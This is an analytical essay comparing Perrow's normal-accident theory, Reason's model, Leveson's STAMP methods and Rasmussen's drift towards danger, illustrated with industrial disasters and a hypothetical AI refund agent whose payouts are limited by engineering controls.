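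Perrow wrote that the interactions in a normal accident are generally incomprehensible for some critical period, as well as unexpected. A crane operator who sees a cable give way above a boiler is watching something that is not part of any production plan, but he knows at once what will follow. The firefighters who boarded the burning tanker Dauntless Colocotronis misunderstood what they heard. They opened a door, heard a series of explosions, and closed it again, believing that the oil was giving off explosive gas. In fact, three small gas tanks, stored inside the door until somebody exchanged them for full ones, had burst in the heat. Perrow doubted that a rule against storing tanks there would have made the ship safer, because nobody could know where the next fire would be.

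Still, this does not make his distinction independent of what people know, because how quickly they understand an accident depends on their training and instruments as well as on the system. Judgements of what was foreseeable also change after the event. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it had an accident similar to Bhopal, though much less harmful, and the inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". Perrow meant this as a warning against hindsight, and it also applies to sorting accidents by whether somebody could have anticipated them.

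Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but they point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. Similarly, a cap on the refund agent's nightly payouts limits the loss whatever the cause. The approach requires only that somebody has named the outcome to avoid, which is easy for a ship but harder for a general-purpose AI model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

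### The chart and the accident rates

Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues argue that if he were right, the complex and tightly coupled industries would have the most accidents, but they don't. He put nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. He rated mining and most manufacturing much lower on both, but mining has always been dangerous, and oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

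This is their weakest objection, because Perrow predicted where *system* accidents would happen. He expected component failures to cause most accidents in every industry, and named mining and manufacturing as industries where such accidents are the common pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 mines have 500 accidents a year, one of them a system accident, and that 1,000 nuclear plants have ten, four of them system accidents. Mines then have fifty times as many accidents, but nuclear plants still have more system accidents, as Perrow's chart predicts. Perrow also wrote that commercial air travel was safer than being at home. Leveson and colleagues count chemical plants as manufacturing, whereas Perrow's chart lists them separately, in the complex and tightly coupled corner. If chemical plants have many accidents, that hardly counts against him.

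The record of nuclear weapons is better evidence, but it is not decisive. Perrow explained the rarity of catastrophes by the number of conditions that must coincide. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as catastrophic, but the wind, population and other necessary conditions did not coincide in any of them. A long run without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with many system accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses with American nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues admit that these can be read as evidence of luck or of strong defences.

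This defence leaves little that could prove Perrow wrong. To test his theory, somebody would have to measure the complexity and coupling of particular systems before counting their system accidents. Perrow knew that he had not done this. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits that he may have inferred the properties of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and he calls this a "possible circularity". He later pointed to a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, which in his view measured both properties effectively and supported his theory.

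A better part of the same objection is that Perrow's chart classifies whole industries. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as by time, control and data, and two plants in one industry may differ in all of them. Hopkins likewise complained in 1999 that Perrow's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues would classify systems by their actual designs. They give the example of space missions, which Perrow thought tightly coupled although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. The example is odd, since in their account of the Mars Polar Lander one stray signal stopped the engines with no chance of recovery. But the principle is sound, and it matters for AI. Even if a program that sorts photographs and an agent that moves money contain the same model, a chart with a single entry for "AI" would be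 useless for both.

### Redundancy and its alternatives

Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits, and strong evidence supports this. Perrow drew on an article by E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers were adding components to guard against common-cause failures, and that the added complexity was itself the source of such failures. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one failed. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

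They disagree with what they take to be his next step, that any effort to make a complex, tightly coupled system safer adds complexity and so makes accidents more likely. Backups help against random breakdowns of single parts but not against design errors, for which engineers have other methods. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or use plugs that fit only the right socket to prevent crossed wires. Several of these methods make a system simpler. The limits of redundancy therefore cannot show that accidents are inevitable.

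This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that safety consists of backups, but Perrow did not think so. Dulac and colleagues wrongly claim that redundancy is the only engineering solution he considers. He wrote that better organisation and technical changes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He also saw no engineering reason for nuclear plants to store spent fuel on top of the reactor building. The last lines of his book, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, include the instruction "redesign this, regardless of short-run costs".

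### Inevitability when coupling is a choice

Perrow's claim was always conditional. He wrote that unexpected interactions of failures are inevitable *given* the characteristics of the system. His critics have disputed his best example and pointed out that people choose those characteristics.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins argues that it was not. He attributes the accident to management failures, especially in communicating information, and notes that this explanation clears the operators of blame just as Perrow's does. Good evidence supports it. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that two technical staff at B&W, which had built the reactor, had identified how misleading the water-level reading could be, and that the industry's response to an earlier event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was notoriously poor. If Hopkins is right, normal-accident theory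 loses its model case, and Bourrier (2011) observes that the theory applies to very few accidents anyway.

Perrow had already conceded part of this. He wrote that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. Evidence of bad management at one plant cannot refute a claim about what would happen under good management. He also complained that investigators who find two bad conditions after an accident blame those conditions without checking how many plants had both and suffered no accident. This is a fair criticism of Hopkins's kind of explanation, but it is not evidence that accidents are inevitable. Perrow's theory implies that well-run plants will have accidents, so it should be supported by at least one example.

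Perrow weakened his position when he welcomed additions to the theory. Sagan had added that the interests of groups within organisations make training ineffective and push safety aside, and Perrow accepted this as a further reason for accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Hopkins replied that such additions replace the theory rather than expand it. He seems right, because in Perrow's purest system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong.

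Late in the debate Perrow restated his claim against researchers on "high reliability organisations", who study why air traffic control or aircraft carriers have so few accidents. According to his opponents' summary in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he insisted that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows the recommended practices, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating. The second point fits badly with his remark elsewhere that almost all systems which began as complex and tightly coupled have since found ways to become less so. He may have meant that complexity and coupling do not change with time unless somebody redesigns the system.

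A little arithmetic helps to show what "inevitable" amounts to. If a plant has a constant chance *p* of a system accident each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For any *p* above zero this approaches 1 as *n* grows, so accidents are inevitable in the long run even in a bakery. The risk over a given period depends on the size of *p*. A hundred plants running for 30 years give 3,000 plant-years. If *p* is 1%, we should expect about 30 accidents, and at least one is practically certain. If a looser design reduces *p* to 0.01%, the expected number is 0.3 and the chance of at least one accident is about 26%. Perrow said that "normal" was not a statement of frequency, so his theory gives no value for *p*. But his advice to abandon certain technologies depends on *p*, unless the possible catastrophe is so large that even a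 26% chance is too much, as he may well have thought for some technologies.

Engineers can change *p*. Leveson and colleagues say that Perrow observed existing systems and mistook their features for fixed properties of the technology. They argue that engineers start without an existing design and usually control how complex and how tightly coupled the new one is. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with few connections and kept the aircraft far apart. American nuclear plants resemble one another because a political decision favoured one basic design. Dulac and colleagues grant that the good record of loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow.

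The two sides barely differ on the facts about reactors. Perrow also reported that the American industry had scaled up a naval design to save money, and that Canadian reactors were said to be more forgiving but far less efficient. Leveson concludes that accidents are not inherent in nuclear power, while Perrow concludes that owners will keep choosing the efficient design because competition rewards it and the public bears much of the cost of an accident. If coupling is a choice, the claim that accidents are inevitable is mostly about owners and regulators and only slightly about engineering. Hopkins's charge that the theory has little relevance to policy looks weak, since the theory supports loosening the coupling, which Leveson's team also advises.

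The small engineering part may be larger for AI. Leveson and colleagues hold that coupling produces complexity in engineered systems, so a designer who loosens the coupling also reduces the complexity. This works for the connections between the refund agent and the retailer's other systems, but not inside the language model, because nobody designed the interactions there and nobody can list how the model will respond to every email. Some harmful and unforeseen action is therefore close to inevitable in Perrow's sense, but the retailer still decides how quickly it takes effect. If the retailer holds all refunds until the next morning, a clerk can cancel several thousand of them before any money moves. But customers then wait a day, and if a competitor pays at once, Perrow would not expect the retailer to keep the delay.

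## How STAMP explains an accident, and how its terms match the older ones

Leveson published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004 as an alternative to both accounts. An investigator using it asks which safety constraint did not hold, and why the people and machines responsible for it did not enforce it. A broken part is one of several things that can make control inadequate.

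### Safety as a property of the whole

Systems theory, which gives the model its name, developed after the Second World War among engineers and biologists who could not understand their systems by studying the parts separately. Its central idea is the emergent property, which belongs to a whole and arises from the way the parts interact. Safety is emergent, whereas weight is not, because an engineer can find the weight of an aircraft by adding up the weights of its parts. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the local ferries triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Testing the cars or the ferries alone would not have revealed the problem.

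Safety constraints keep such interactions harmless. At Bhopal, the constraint was that methyl isocyanate must not come into contact with water. Leveson distinguishes between passive and active controls for enforcing a constraint. A passive control works by its presence alone. For example, a designer can run the circuit for a high-power outlet through the door that shields it, so that opening the door cuts the power. An active control must act in time. For the same outlet, a sensor would detect the open door, a computer would interpret the signal, and a switch would cut the power before anybody touched the outlet. Active controls are more flexible, but they can go wrong in more ways.

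Leveson also counts maintenance procedures, laws, insurance, workplace culture and self-interest as controls. She includes fences and containment vessels too, so Reason's defences are all controls in her sense, and Hopkins had some reason to call the two approaches very similar. Her approach differs in how it explains the way active controls work and fail.

### The control loop

A control loop has a controller, which may be a person or a machine, and a process that it controls. The controller issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out the state of the process, and contain a model of the process. A thermostat meets all four with only a set temperature, a switch for the heating, a thermometer, and a record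 of the current temperature with a rule for when to switch.

That record and rule are the thermostat's process model, the controller's picture of what it controls. An air traffic controller needs a far larger one, which psychologists would call a mental model. Someone who supervises an automatic controller needs two models, one of the process and one of the automatic controller. Engineers can usually point to the variables that hold a conventional program's process model, but for the language model in the retailer's refund agent, they can only infer its "picture" of an email from what it does.

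Leveson holds that accidents, particularly those without component failures, most often result from a mismatch between the controller's process model and the actual process. The captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise assumed that the bow doors were closed. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no light to show their position. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed that power had reached a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.

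The remedy may then be far from the part that broke. Leveson and Thomas describe how pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it stops, but the simulator's software left this movement out, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best solution was to add the dip to the software.

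Loops also take time. Commands take effect late, processes respond slowly, and sensors report at intervals. For a process that loses money at a steady rate, the loss before anyone can intervene is

rate of loss × total delay in the loop.

Suppose the refund agent pays out $40 every ten seconds, or $14,400 an hour. If a clerk sees the totals every eight hours, the retailer may lose as much as $115,200 before she notices. At that rate, she has to stop the payments within about 21 minutes to keep the loss below $5,000. The retailer can stay under that limit by shortening the delay or slowing the payments.

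### From the legislature to the machine

The process in one loop may be a controller in another. Leveson's general diagram starts with the legislature, which passes laws and funds regulators. The next level contains regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts, followed by the company's management, then the managers of a particular project or operation, and finally the people and computers that run the physical process. Each level constrains the one below through laws, standards, policies or work instructions, and receives audits, incident reports and complaints in return.

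She adapted this hierarchy from Rasmussen and Svedung, whose model covers only system operation. She added a second hierarchy for development and linked the two, because a manufacturer must tell users what its engineers assumed. The designers of heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, the developers needed to know.

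Problems also arise between controllers on the same level. When the American helicopters were shot down over Iraq, a surveillance officer believed she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too. Each understanding was coherent on its own, but together they left no one responsible for tracking the helicopters.

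Leveson's 2004 paper sorts the ways in which a loop can go wrong into three classes, which apply at every level.

- *Inadequate enforcement of constraints.* Nobody identified the hazard, or the controller's actions did not prevent it. The controller's procedure or program may be wrong, its process model may be wrong, or several controllers may have coordinated badly.
- *Inadequate execution of control actions.* The controller gave the right command, but it got lost on the way or the equipment did not carry it out. A valve that sticks belongs here.
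- *Inadequate or missing feedback.* The designers provided none, or it arrived late, or the instrument or the channel was faulty.

### The reactor that overheated

Leveson's standard example comes from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, who described it in 1982. In a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser attached to it. The programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was if any fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor reported a low oil level in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held all its settings. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

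In the control loop, the computer is the controller and the reactor is the process. The valves carried out their commands, so execution was adequate. The relief valve opened as designed. The computer would have held its settings whether the signal about the gearbox was true or false, so the main flaw is in enforcement. Holding every setting is a sensible response to a fault when the plant is running steadily, but not during a change. The program did not represent that a reaction had started and needed more cooling.

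The investigator then moves up a level and asks what the engineers who wrote the instruction and the people who reviewed it believed about the process. Leveson's 2004 account does not cover these people or who heard the alarm.

Even in this simple case, the constraint is harder to state than it looks. Leveson writes that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor, so the program must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. She also suggests a mechanical interlock that would keep the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. Read literally, none of these would have prevented the accident, because some water was flowing. The plant violated a more general constraint, that the reactor must stay below a certain temperature. An engineer who had turned that constraint into the rule "water valve open" would have believed the plant was safe.

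### STPA: looking for control flaws before an accident

Two methods apply STAMP. One of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is for finding hazards before an accident, and Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

1. *Define the purpose.* The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, so a release of toxic gas is a hazard even on a day when the wind carries it out to sea. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint: "the reactor exceeds its safe temperature" becomes "the reactor must stay below its safe temperature".
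2. *Model the control structure.* They draw the controllers, control actions and feedback, first in outline and then in more detail.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* They go through every control action and ask in what circumstances it could lead to a hazard.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They ask why a controller might take such an action, and why a safe action might not have its effect.

The table applies the four types of unsafe control action from Step 3 to the reactor. The closed water valve example comes from teaching slides published by IPA, a Japanese information technology agency, and the other examples follow the same pattern.

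| Type | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The computer does not open the water valve although the catalyst valve is open |
| The controller acts when it should not | The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer opens the water valve some time after the catalyst valve |
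| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The computer stops increasing the water before there is enough to cool the reaction |

The last row describes the real accident, and an analyst could have written it without knowing anything about gearboxes. In step 4 she would have asked what could make the computer stop too soon. If she had read the instruction to hold all settings after a fault, it would have been one of her answers. The practical argument for STPA is that the analyst works backwards from a short list of dangerous actions, so she does not have to imagine every fault that might occur in the plant.

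### CAST: looking for them afterwards

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for analysing accidents that have already happened. In Leveson's 2011 book, the investigator first establishes the events closest to the loss, defines the system and the hazards, and documents the control structure. The investigator then analyses the physical process and works up through the higher levels of the control structure. The last steps are to examine communication and coordination between controllers, look at how the structure changed over time, and write recommendations. Leveson criticises event chains, but the investigator still uses one in CAST to decide which controls to ask about.

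Leveson applied the method to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, and summarises the result in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the new catalyst pellets and produced gas. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, which burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Until then all the safety equipment had worked as designed.

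Leveson explains the operators' apparent error of continuing to add heat by their process model. They had no training in starting up the plant, the control system was set up for normal running and gave them hardly any help, and the display did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations. At the next level up, managers let operators without the necessary experience write the work instructions, which no safety expert reviewed. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

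An investigator who followed Reason could have reported all of this, classing the added heat as an active failure and the rest as latent conditions. CAST adds a standard set of questions to ask about each person: what they were responsible for, what they believed, and what feedback could have corrected them. Asking these questions also reveals gaps in the evidence. Leveson admits that some of the managers' reasons can only be guessed from the official report, and says that investigators with a control view could have asked about them.

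### Translating the older terms

Most of Reason's and Perrow's vocabulary has a counterpart in STAMP, but few of the counterparts are exact.

| Older term | Nearest term in STAMP | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Active failure (Reason) | Unsafe control action | A machine can take one, and it may be following its instructions |
| Latent condition (Reason) | Missing control or feedback at a higher level | The analyst must say who should have controlled what |
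| Hole in a defence (Reason) | Unenforced safety constraint | A constraint that nobody thought of counts as well |
| Incomprehensibility (Perrow) | Wrong process model | A property of the system becomes a flaw in a controller |
| Tight coupling (Perrow) | Feedback slower than the process | The fixed order of steps and the lack of substitutes drop out |
| No exact term | Unsafe interaction of parts that all meet their specifications | Reason can stretch "latent condition" to cover it; Perrow has no category for it |
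| Inevitability (Perrow) | No term | See below |
| Power to impose risks on others (Perrow) | No term | See below |

Reason's terms lose the least meaning when translated into STAMP's. "Latent condition" becomes more precise, because an auditor can look for a missing feedback channel more easily than for a general weakness. "Active failure" fits less neatly than it appears to in the table. The worker at Bhopal who left out the safety disk was a controller of the pipe-washing, but he was also carrying out someone else's order, so an analyst can record his omission as an unsafe control action or as inadequate execution of a supervisor's control action.

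Perrow's terms change more when translated into STAMP's. What he called incomprehensibility becomes a "wrong process model", which better training or a better display might fix. Often they would, as the simulator pedals show. But the STAMP term implies that an adequate process model is possible, which Perrow disputed for the most complex systems.

STAMP also drops Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable, for a related reason. Leveson agrees that engineers can build software that nobody can understand, and she takes this as a reason for more disciplined design. She thinks society will mostly refuse to go back to simple machines or to live with higher risk. Her 2026 paper defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. An analyst who adopts this definition can say that a control is weak, but cannot express Perrow's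 claim that some accident will happen eventually even when every control is as good as people can make it.

Perrow also argued that the deepest issue about dangerous technologies is the power of a few people to impose risks on many others for their own benefit. A STAMP diagram can show who has authority over whom, and a regulator too weak to restrain a company would count as inadequate control. But Leveson lists lobbying, along with accidents and government reports, as feedback to the legislature about how well its controls work. Perrow would have seen lobbying as a way for companies to control the legislature. STPA has a similar limitation at the start, when "stakeholders" decide which losses count. Leveson and Thomas say management, government regulations or customers may define these losses, so people who live near a plant depend on others to include theirs.

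### Could any accident count against STAMP?

Leveson writes in her 2011 book that in any accident, at least one of these *must* have occurred: the control actions needed to enforce the safety constraints were missing, badly timed or unsafe, or the controller provided the right ones and nobody followed them. This is true by definition, so no accident could show that the model is wrong. A safety constraint is whatever has to hold to avoid a loss, so after any loss some constraint did not hold. If an investigator proves that the plant satisfied every listed constraint, the list was incomplete, which is also inadequate control. If a meteorite hits the plant, the controls did not handle an external disturbance.

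Reason's model has the same weakness, and so does Perrow's when "design failure" covers every bad result, so Leveson's supporters cannot criticise only the older accounts for it. Their best defence resembles the one Reason gave for his own model. Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, and Leveson hypothesised in 2004 that systems theory is a useful way to analyse them. A definition of accidents as inadequate control can therefore be judged by whether it is useful, even though it cannot be false.

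Statements made with STAMP can also be proved false if they are written down in advance. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because "unsafe" makes the definition circular. They want the actual condition, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. A list of such conditions is wrong if a loss comes from a hazard that is not on it. CAST lacks this protection because its user already knows the outcome and can always find a constraint to fit, as an investigator can with "latent condition".

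Leveson describes a 2022 test by Kamran Jamal and colleagues that STPA could have failed. An experienced team had examined part of a fertiliser plant before it opened, using HAZOP, a standard method in which engineers go through a design looking for deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw in the handling of a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which did not know about the fire, applied STPA to the design documents from before the opening and found the fire's causes. It had less than half the people and time.

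The result supports STPA, but the test was biased in its favour. The researchers applied STPA to a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that incident. A fairer trial would also include plants where HAZOP had caught the problem. It would count false leads as well, since a method that lists enough scenarios will eventually include the right one.

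### Four questions

STAMP is not equivalent to the older accounts, because their vocabulary has no exact term for accidents without failures and STAMP has none for inevitability or power. The two are close to equivalent for accidents such as Bhopal, where managers had weakened the defences and an audit had warned of it.

Only a comparison can show whether the method finds causes that other methods miss, and the analysts should not know the outcome in advance. This is difficult for CAST because its users often start from a report by other investigators. The CAST analysis of Moerdijk, for example, takes most of its facts from the Dutch Safety Board, whose report Leveson praises for looking beyond the failures.

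STAMP's longer list of causes is of little use if it leads to the same repairs. In the reactor case, an engineer who thinks in terms of reliability would fit a better gearbox or sensor and leave the dangerous instruction in place. An investigator who follows Reason would probably rewrite the instruction, as Leveson would. Leveson differs more from Perrow, who treats abandoning the technology as a standard option, while she treats it as a last resort. She expected STAMP to be of little use in lawsuits because it does not assign the accident to a particular person or group. That may help people speak openly to investigators, but it may also suit a company that wants responsibility spread across many people.

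Leveson complained that event chains depend on who draws them, and the same complaint can be made about STAMP. A competent analyst could say that the reactor's computer had an incomplete process model, that its control procedure was badly designed, or that its designers had not identified the hazard. Leveson's 2004 classification lists each of these separately. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal procedure for step 4 of STPA and reports that it makes the analysis more rigorous and repeatable, but adds rules and takes longer to teach. This implies that the older way of building scenarios left analysts more room to differ. If two teams drew different control structures for the same AI incident and found different causes, they would share STAMP's vocabulary but still disagree about what went wrong.

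## Evidence over time: Rasmussen's account of drift towards danger

A diagram of a control structure shows who controls whom at one moment. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator must also explain how the structure changed before the accident, and Leveson relies on Rasmussen for this. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge came from organisations moving towards them over time, rather than from a coincidence of independent failures. The organisations moved this way because people responded sensibly to ordinary pressure for more output and less effort. Rasmussen called this movement migration, which is what "drift towards danger" means here.

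### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen began with the fact that instructions are always incomplete, because the people who write them cannot foresee every circumstance. Workers therefore choose how and when to do much of their work, and hardly anyone follows rules to the letter. Civil servants can even protest without striking by following every rule.

Rasmussen drew the freedom people have in how they do their work as a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident. Inside the space, people vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But two pressures make the organisation drift towards the boundary of acceptable performance.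 Managers push for lower cost, away from economic failure, and workers look for the easiest way to do the job, away from overload.

Rasmussen thought that a safety campaign counters the drift towards danger only for as long as the campaign continues, because the pressures causing the drift never stop.

Defence in depth makes the drift hard to notice. If a worker skips one safeguard, nothing happens, because the others still hold. How close she is to an accident therefore depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, which she usually can't see. Rasmussen expected safeguards in such systems to decay steadily wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. Eventually, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" is enough to trigger an accident. He added that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, another would very likely have triggered the accident at another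 time. Removing the "root cause" therefore leaves the organisation as close to an accident as before, and still drifting towards one.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the pressures combine. Suppose that an organisation starts 10 units from the boundary. Cost and effort carry it 0.15 units closer each week, and a safety campaign pushes it back by 0.05. The net drift is 0.1 units a week, so on average the organisation reaches the boundary after

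10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 weeks.

Doubling the strength of the campaign halves the net drift to 0.05 units a week and doubles the average time to reach the boundary to 200 weeks. Dropping the campaign shortens the time to 67 weeks. Individual organisations can differ widely from these averages. With the original campaign, if an organisation's position also varies at random by about one unit a week, about half of organisations cross the boundary within about 70 weeks.

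Rasmussen doubted that a wider starting margin, such as 20 units, would last. Drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes, for example, adapted to them and used up some of the added safety. A wider margin can even make matters worse if the redesigned system gives less warning before it goes out of control. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He thought that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. For the retailer's refund agent, this would mean showing the clerk the night's total next to the most the retailer can afford to lose.

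### Neither a dormant defect nor a surprise

A latent condition is a defect that does no harm until something triggers it, whereas drift is a gradual change. An auditor can find a latent condition in one visit but needs at least two to see drift. Suppose the retailer's manager raises the threshold for the clerk's approval by 3% every month to save staff time. Each increase is too small to worry anybody, but the threshold doubles in two years. The high threshold is then a latent condition that arose through drift. The distinction affects the repair, because the threshold will probably rise again if the retailer lowers it once without easing the pressure on staff time.

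Rasmussen similarly distinguished his account from Reason's. He placed Reason's "resident pathogens" among theories that describe behaviour by how it departs from a norm, and his own account among those that describe what shapes behaviour. This understates Reason's account, which also explains why executives favour production over safety. But Reason's account gives no grounds to expect that an organisation will deteriorate over time.

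Drift is also systematic, whereas Perrow's system accidents come as a surprise. Leveson stresses that people adapt by optimising, not at random, so the direction of drift should be predictable and perhaps controllable. Both accounts can still apply to the same accident. Cutting costs usually means cutting slack, so an organisation may drift into the tight coupling Perrow warned about, and the combination of failures that finally causes harm may surprise everyone.

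### What Leveson took, and what she left

Leveson turned Rasmussen's boundary into safety constraints. In her version, people and organisations can adapt freely as long as they stay within the constraints, so an investigator should ask why the controls did not prevent or detect the changes that breached them. This adds an account of change that Reason's and Perrow's terms lack. But the control structure diagram does not show such change, and Leveson and colleagues call for a second model of the pressures that degrade the structure over time. An analyst who draws only the control structure will miss drift as easily as one who uses Reason's Swiss cheese model.

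Leveson objected that Rasmussen and Svedung kept the chain of events, although the upper levels of their model work by control. The same objection applies to Rasmussen's 1997 paper. A diagram in that paper maps an accident in which a truck carrying oil left a narrow road in the snow, hit a boulder and spilled its load into a drinking-water reservoir. Budgets, regulations and competition between hauliers appear at the top, and the sequence of events from the skid to the spill appears at the bottom. Leveson also criticised the emphasis on what happens after the hazard has appeared, which she attributed to Rasmussen's background in the process industries.

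She is right about the diagram, but the event chain at the bottom of Rasmussen's map is more a flaw in his notation than in his theory. He used the map only as a first step, to identify the people whose decisions mattered. He then asked what each of them was trying to achieve, what they knew about the actual state of the system, whether they could control it, and whether they were committed to safety. Apart from commitment, these questions are close to the conditions for control that Leveson took from Ashby.

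### Two disasters and a simulation

Rasmussen's main illustration is a causal tree of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, with six starting points: the design of the ship, the design of the harbours, the cargo, the passengers, the traffic schedule and the operation of the ship. Shipyard work had added weight, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The company moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and managers put the crew under time pressure. People in separate departments were each trying to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole situation.

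The tree supports Rasmussen's claim that the decisions were local and reasonable. It supports his claim about drift less well, because it has no time axis and includes fixed conditions such as the design of a berth. An investigator who followed Reason could list nearly everything in the tree as a latent condition.

Bhopal is a better example, because several things got worse there in succession. The company put off maintenance, cut the workforce and changed its rules for replacing workers between shifts, as well as switching off the refrigeration. Leveson points out that nobody decided to make the plant dangerous. It became dangerous through a series of decisions, each of which reduced the safety margin a little. Bhopal also partly tests Rasmussen's claim about root causes. A similar leak the year before shows that a dangerous release did not depend on that particular worker on that particular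 night. But the earlier leak caused no catastrophe, which shows that a trigger in a badly run plant does not always lead to disaster. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, go further than this evidence allows when they write that once a system has migrated to an unsafe state, accidents are inevitable unless somebody brings it back.

A further weakness of both examples is that Rasmussen chose organisations that had suffered disasters and looked back for pressure and decay. Companies under the same pressure that never had an accident do not appear in court reports. Leveson and colleagues made the same criticism of researchers on high reliability organisations, who chose organisations with good records and credited their practices for the result. In the toy calculation with random variation, about two in three drifting organisations reach the boundary within 100 weeks,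 but so do about three in ten that do not drift. An accident is therefore only about twice as likely with drift as without it. Investigators who know only that an accident occurred can infer little about whether the organisation was drifting, and they need a record of its path over time to find out.

Leveson and colleagues describe a programme that seems to have resisted drift. SUBSAFE, which the US Navy runs to keep its submarines from flooding, had gone 45 years without losing a vessel through a failure of hull integrity. The Navy cannot go out of business, has few goals that compete with preventing flooding, and works out of public view. Rasmussen would predict less drift where the pressure to cut costs is weak. However, SUBSAFE also has a very narrow task and strict command, and one programme cannot show which of these conditions explains its record.

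Simulation lets researchers study drift towards danger without waiting for a disaster. System dynamics is a method for computing how quantities change when they influence one another through feedback loops and delays. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) applies it to the safety culture of NASA's manned space programme. The programme was under considerable pressure. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

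Leveson and colleagues later applied the approach to the organisation that was to return astronauts to the Moon, from Congress down to the engineers. They found that trying to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because rushed work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Putting effort into safety early improved both schedule and budget, since engineers found problems before they became expensive to fix. This surprised the managers, though safety engineers would probably have expected it.

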